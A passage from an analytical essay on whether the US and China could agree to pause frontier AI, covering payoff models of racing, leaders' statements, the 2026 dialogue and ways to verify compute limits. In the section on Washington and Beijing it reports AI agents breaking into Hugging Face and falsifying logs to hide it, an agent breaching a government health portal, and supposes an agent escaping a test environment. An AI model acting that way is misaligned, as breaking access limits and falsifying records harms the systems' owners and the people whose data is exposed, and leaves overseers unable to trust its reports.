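Some opponents of a pause accept that both sides would be better off stopping but think neither can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owners "complete dominance", as Katzke and Futerman quote him. If that is right and violations are hard to detect, a state that pauses takes an enormous risk. A state could therefore refuse to pause without being reckless. Roussel and colleagues report that researchers' median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and when q is 5 per cent the example is a prisoner's dilemma.

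The payoffs matter as much as the probability. If a loss of control has a payoff of −100 instead of −10, building alone is worse than joint restraint once q exceeds about 2 per cent. Two governments that agreed on the probability could still disagree about whether to race if one gave more weight to human extinction.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This is the reaction premise again. It weakens the case for racing if the opponent would otherwise have held back, but not if the opponent had already decided to build.

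Other critics would oppose a pause even if everyone observed it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". If China paused too, only the objection about China would no longer apply. Fudenberg and Koh cite others who warn that government intervention could protect the profits of firms already in the lead.

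A government that agreed with these critics could be in deadlock. Suppose the economic benefits of racing side by side made a race without a disaster worth 5 to each country instead of 3. Joint racing would then be worth 5 − 15q on average, which is more than joint restraint when q is below about 6.7 per cent. Below that threshold, the government would refuse even a perfectly enforced moratorium. At a q of 10 per cent it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20 per cent in an assurance game.

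### What the leading firms have said

The heads of two leading AI firms have described preferences close to those in an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

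In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

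These statements fit conditional restraint, though they are weak evidence for it. A firm that expects some competitors to refuse loses little by offering to slow down if all the others slow down too. Many governments made similar offers to the United Nations in 1962. A firm in the lead may also benefit from a general slowdown that preserves its position.

Amodei had also argued in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a passage that Katzke and Futerman criticise. That argument is compatible with favouring joint restraint, since someone who most wants restraint may still race if he expects the other side to. But Beijing has reason to take both the earlier essay and the later one into account.

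### Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, neither of which limits what the two countries may develop. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

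The two governments also described their aims differently. China had stressed keeping advanced systems under human control, while Trump said before the summit that he opposed new rules that might slow development, although the authorities could intervene when necessary (Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026)). China's description of the talks in The Express Tribune's headline, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), does not suggest a step towards a pause.

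InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not yet given a starting date for the incident channel, defined which incidents would justify using it, or said what each side would disclose. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report.

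A warning channel could keep a government from mistaking a rival's AI accident for a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent escaped its test environment and attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think Washington had ordered it. Milder incidents have already happened. VOA describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

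Honest reports of such incidents could also bring the two governments' estimates of q closer together. This may be how the dialogue could help restraint most, since a government that thinks the danger is small will not stop just because it trusts its rival. McGuire told a panel that the talks could help both sides understand the risks and build confidence, but that the summit's modest results might be close to the most that the relationship allowed.

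### Regional rivals with smaller AI industries

Most of these models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the necessary computing power and talent are highly concentrated. If they are right, India and Pakistan, or Saudi Arabia and Iran, do not yet face the choice that the neighbour argument describes, because none of them could build superintelligence alone. Their safety depends more on what the US and Chinese governments and a few firms decide. Distance also offers little protection. VOA reported that, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

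Regional rivals could still compete over less advanced AI, such as for drones or cyberattacks, and one country might start a national programme in response to a neighbour's. Timing alone would be poor evidence of such a response. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave governments everywhere a reason to act in the same few years, so two rivals could have started programmes at about the same time without reacting to each other. And a government that wants AI for its hospitals and exports would want it whether or not its neighbour had it.

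A government would provide better evidence if it gave a rival's programme as its reason for starting its own, and changed its plans when the rival changed course. The strongest evidence would be an offer to limit its programme if the rival accepted the same limits. Chile made its neighbours such an offer on nuclear weapons in 1962.

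## Whether an AI agreement could be verified well enough to reassure rivals

An offer to limit an AI programme if a rival does the same gives little reassurance unless each side can check on the other. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but an AI model is a computer file that can fit on a few disks, even if it took months to train. No instrument can yet show what harm a model might do in a way that all experts would accept. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

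Most proposals therefore concentrate on what a developer needs to make a model. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers computing power one of the most promising things to check, because developers cannot do without it. Inspectors could count specialised chips, measure the electricity a data centre uses, or estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) a training run used. Researchers usually count chips in H100-equivalents, after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

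### How low to set the limit

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to destroy humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The ban would prevent developers from training another model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

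*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which limit training compute. The limits range from MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher.

The choice largely determines what inspectors have to find. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the table is based on an assumed 40 per cent of that rate in training.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
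|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 290 days |

A cheater would need a cluster of nearly 100,000 chips to break the higher limit within a year, but 100 chips would be enough to break the lower one. MIRI's draft therefore also limits unmonitored groups to 16 chips, which would take about five years to break the lower limit.

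Existing models have already passed the lower limit, so breaking it would not by itself win a race. MIRI's researchers chose that limit because nobody knows how large a training run it would take to produce a dangerous model.

### Following the chips, the work and the people

A chip registry would resemble the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of those chips, and three companies supply the fast memory they need. Inspectors at these few plants could record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. If a country declared 1.9 million chips but the makers had delivered 2 million, it would have to account for the other 100,000, some of which might have broken. No international registry exists, and a new one would not by itself find chips that companies had already sold.

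Site visits would show whether declared chips were still in place, but nobody can tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* therefore proposes that the United States and China let each other's inspectors into their AI companies, where they could also read internal messages, work logs and code. This needs no new technology, but neither government has agreed to it.

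*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) combines six layers of verification that rely on the chips themselves, equipment beside them, and people. The equipment would include taps on network cables and sensors that measure power. Network traffic helps distinguish training from customer use, because training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while chips answering customers' questions can work in small groups. Such taps and sensors exist, but no one has built a system that could withstand a hostile government. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* offers a first design, and its author wants critics to look for weaknesses on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

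Devices on the chips themselves are further from use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes adding a secure processor that could count a chip's operations and enforce agreed limits, inside an enclosure that would reveal tampering. The paper lists both the processor and the enclosure as future projects.

Inspectors could also check records of past training. A developer would save copies of a model at intervals, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training and compare the results. If 1 per cent of the intervals were false, rerunning 300 of them would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. Rounding can make the results differ slightly even when the records are accurate, so inspectors would have to allow some tolerance, and a cheat might hide something within it. The method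 is still a research proposal, and it would not detect training on undeclared chips.

People may be the best source of information about a secret project. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills for the work their agreement would ban, so inspectors could interview many of them. Suppose each person on a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year would be 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. A government would choose loyal staff and watch them, so the true figures could be much lower. Intelligence agencies already recruit informants, but the international whistleblower programmes in these proposals do not yet exist.

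### What could stay hidden

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large chillers or cooling towers, which are unusual for a building that size. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

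Electricity records have the same weakness. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a container full of chips.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a government could hide a data center under the sea, although it is unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough to train a frontier model. But the 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

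Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on how much computing power could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. There may be no chips in secret data centres, but a rival would have to allow for some.

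The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends a US-China agreement called Plan A. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, the plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips. Applied to today's stock, that would leave about 300,000 chips untracked.

A small secret AI project would progress slowly, giving inspectors years to find it. In the model in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research. A secret project with a hundredth of an open project's computing power would therefore work at a tenth of its speed, taking ten years to do what the open project could do in one, leaving out growth in computing and ideas from elsewhere. If inspectors had even a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, independently of earlier years, they would have a 65 per cent chance over the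 decade. A rival that learned of the project could then restart its own open data centres and work ten times as fast.

### How much time a rival has to respond

A state that cheated openly could move much faster. Like the owner of a sealed stock of enriched uranium, the owner of an inspected data centre can expel the inspectors and start using it the same day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this breakout time stays short as long as the chips exist. If countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the civil uses of AI.

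Gan's model estimates how long a country would have to answer a secret violation. Two countries pause their AI work, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. This is longer than its original lag because it had been getting 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, which help less as the gap closes. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that cheats after one year needs only 8.6 months, and one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7.

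The leader has to discover the violation and restart within that time. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating without a timely response 3.2, and being caught, after which both race, 1. If P is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2P on average. It brings no advantage if

3.2 − 2.2P ≤ 2.5, so P ≥ 0.32.

Inspection also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains by avoiding a race. With Gan's invented costs, the most inspection that both would pay for gives a 49 per cent chance of catching the follower when it needs 12 months to catch up, but only 27 per cent when it needs 5.7 months. The chance falls below the required 32 per cent after about 19 months. Doubling the cost of inspection would rule out an agreement from the start, while halving it would keep the chance high enough for about 32 months, still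 short of the five-year pause that Plan A calls for.

Deterrence at this level may not reassure a rival either. In the earlier AI example with a 20 per cent risk of losing control, a state held back only if it was at least two-thirds sure its rival would too. Suppose it starts out 50 per cent sure. A clean report raises that to 60 per cent if inspectors catch 32 per cent of violations, and to 66 per cent if they catch 49 per cent, which is still just short of two-thirds. The state could reasonably start out more confident if it expected inspections to deter its rival, but to judge that it would need to know how much the rival had to gain by cheating.

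Gan admits that no evidence determines his payoffs, and the countdown depends on debatable assumptions. He treats even a temporary loss of the lead as decisive, but in his simulation, if the follower cheats throughout a three-year pause and the leader does not respond, the leader still reaches the final stage first after restarting. Governments could also slow the growth in computing power, and two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production. The model is more useful for showing why a long pause needs stronger inspection each year than for predicting when one would fail.

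Gan says less about a follower that suspects the leader. Gan assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond to a violation by the leader, but does not derive that figure. A country that starts behind has more reason to fear that it could never catch up.

Real institutions are often much slower than this, as the IAEA's six years over Iran showed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so neither country could wait for a process as slow as the IAEA's. Scher and colleagues propose letting the United States and China gather their own evidence and giving both seats on the council that governs the agreement. Countries could then impose sanctions or, as a last resort, disrupt a violator's project.

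### Better algorithms and stolen models

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given AI capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. A project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 3,300 after a year and 120 after four, shrinking from a site that satellites can usually find to one that nearly fits in a container. A cheat that kept the same number of hidden chips could instead finish three times as fast after a year, leaving its rival less time to respond. The cheat's lead would grow if the new methods stayed secret, though the rival could use them to catch up if they became public.

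Progress can also come in jumps. The MIRI proposal cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The parties to an agreement might have almost no warning of another such discovery, which is why MIRI's draft would restrict some research as well as large training runs. But ideas are harder to inspect than data centres, and governments would first have to agree on which research to ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to check compliance but leaves that question open.

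A state that steals a model doesn't need a training run, so inspectors who count chips would see nothing unusual. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, fills one terabyte, which an ordinary internet connection of a gigabit a second can transmit in a little over two hours. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* assumes that a standard operation by a leading state's hackers lasts a year and has a budget of up to $10 million, which is very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

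If one country stole the other's models during a pause, the two could end up with equal capabilities. In Gan's example, an agreement between equally capable countries works only if a cheating country would need a lead of about seven months to gain a decisive advantage. A verified agreement would therefore also depend on how well each country protected its models, but letting in inspectors could make those models easier to steal.

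### Inspectors who learn too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that arms control monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Sometimes no level of monitoring does both. They use this trade-off to explain why outsiders could not settle doubts about Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, and why the superpowers limited so few of their weapons during the Cold War.

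The problem could be severe for AI. Inspectors who read a company's code to look for forbidden research would learn the methods that make its models better. Gan's calculations leave out the value of these lost secrets. If the secrets each country lost were worth as much to it as the money it spent on inspection, the total cost would double, and in his example no agreement would be possible. The follower could also use what its inspectors learned to catch up sooner. More access can therefore make detection more likely but leave less time to respond.

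The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal verification scheme as one that proves compliance while both sides keep their most important secrets. The Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines arrangements in which both sides check the hardware and code used for the inspection. Such a system could examine a company's records inside a sealed room and report only whether the company complied.

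Neither side would want to trust a computer built by the other. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that perfect protection is unnecessary, because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to worry about being caught. The inspectors could bring a computer they trusted, while the host controlled everything that left the room. The host would still need to be sure that the answers did not contain smuggled secrets, but a report of a few words leaves much less room for them than notes taken by a visiting inspector.

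The sealed room works only for declared sites. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand entry to sites they suspect. If a suspected building is on a military base, inspectors still have to see inside it, and the host might refuse for reasons unrelated to AI.

Plan A would disclose some of these secrets. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI so that neither had to worry about the other cutting corners. Open research would make it harder to hide a secret project behind legitimate work and would spread knowledge about safety. But the leading country would lose much of its advantage, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their own agreement. A government that mainly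 wanted to stay ahead would probably refuse both plans.

### Civil and military computing

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains why some technologies are harder to control than others. Military and civil uses may look alike, so inspectors need more access to detect a violation. The technology may also be used widely in the economy and the armed forces, so the extra access exposes more secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

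The same AI models can serve civil and military users, and armed forces are putting AI into many of their systems. Enriched uranium is easier to control than AI, since few businesses need it and inspectors can measure how close it is to weapons grade.

An agreement could limit the size of training runs whatever their purpose, so that inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was civil or military. They would still have to enter military data centres, because an exemption would let a cheat train there. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also questions whether counting total training operations would be enough to prevent evasion. A developer can improve a finished model with further training, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers, and inspectors who looked only for one enormous run might miss both.

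### Could two countries start by themselves?

The United States and China could inspect each other's AI projects before there is a worldwide treaty, as Argentina and Brazil inspected each other's nuclear facilities before joining the NPT. The United States and China have most of the leading AI developers, and each has intelligence agencies that could check the inspectors' results. Scher and colleagues propose starting with measures to build confidence and make AI projects more open, and adding the strict limits later.

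A useful first experiment might involve one commercial data centre in each country, with little secret work on site. Inspectors from the other country would count the chips, install meters and try to identify undisclosed training runs. The Institute for Progress in Washington recommends that the American government coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre and fund research on verification. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes that a publicly funded team try to defeat verification systems and publish the results, including failures. The experiment would provide no information about secret data centres elsewhere, but it could give both governments a measured detection rate for undisclosed training runs.

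Neither government has announced anything of the kind. The purpose of their new dialogue is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to both governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Even the incident channel would require some secrecy. Triolo told VOA that whether it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

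It is also unclear who would run the inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies with some relevant expertise or authority, none of which is clearly responsible for testing models or reducing risks with China. It describes a similar problem among China's ministries and security services.

NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, expects regulation to restrain the United States more than China, and says that China has often accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid enforcement. This is a reason to distrust an agreement that depends on courts or fines. It is a weaker objection if the United States would respond to a violation by resuming its own work, provided that it detected the violation in time.

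A deal between two countries would also work for only a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two would have that long to bring others in or agree on what to do about a country that refused.
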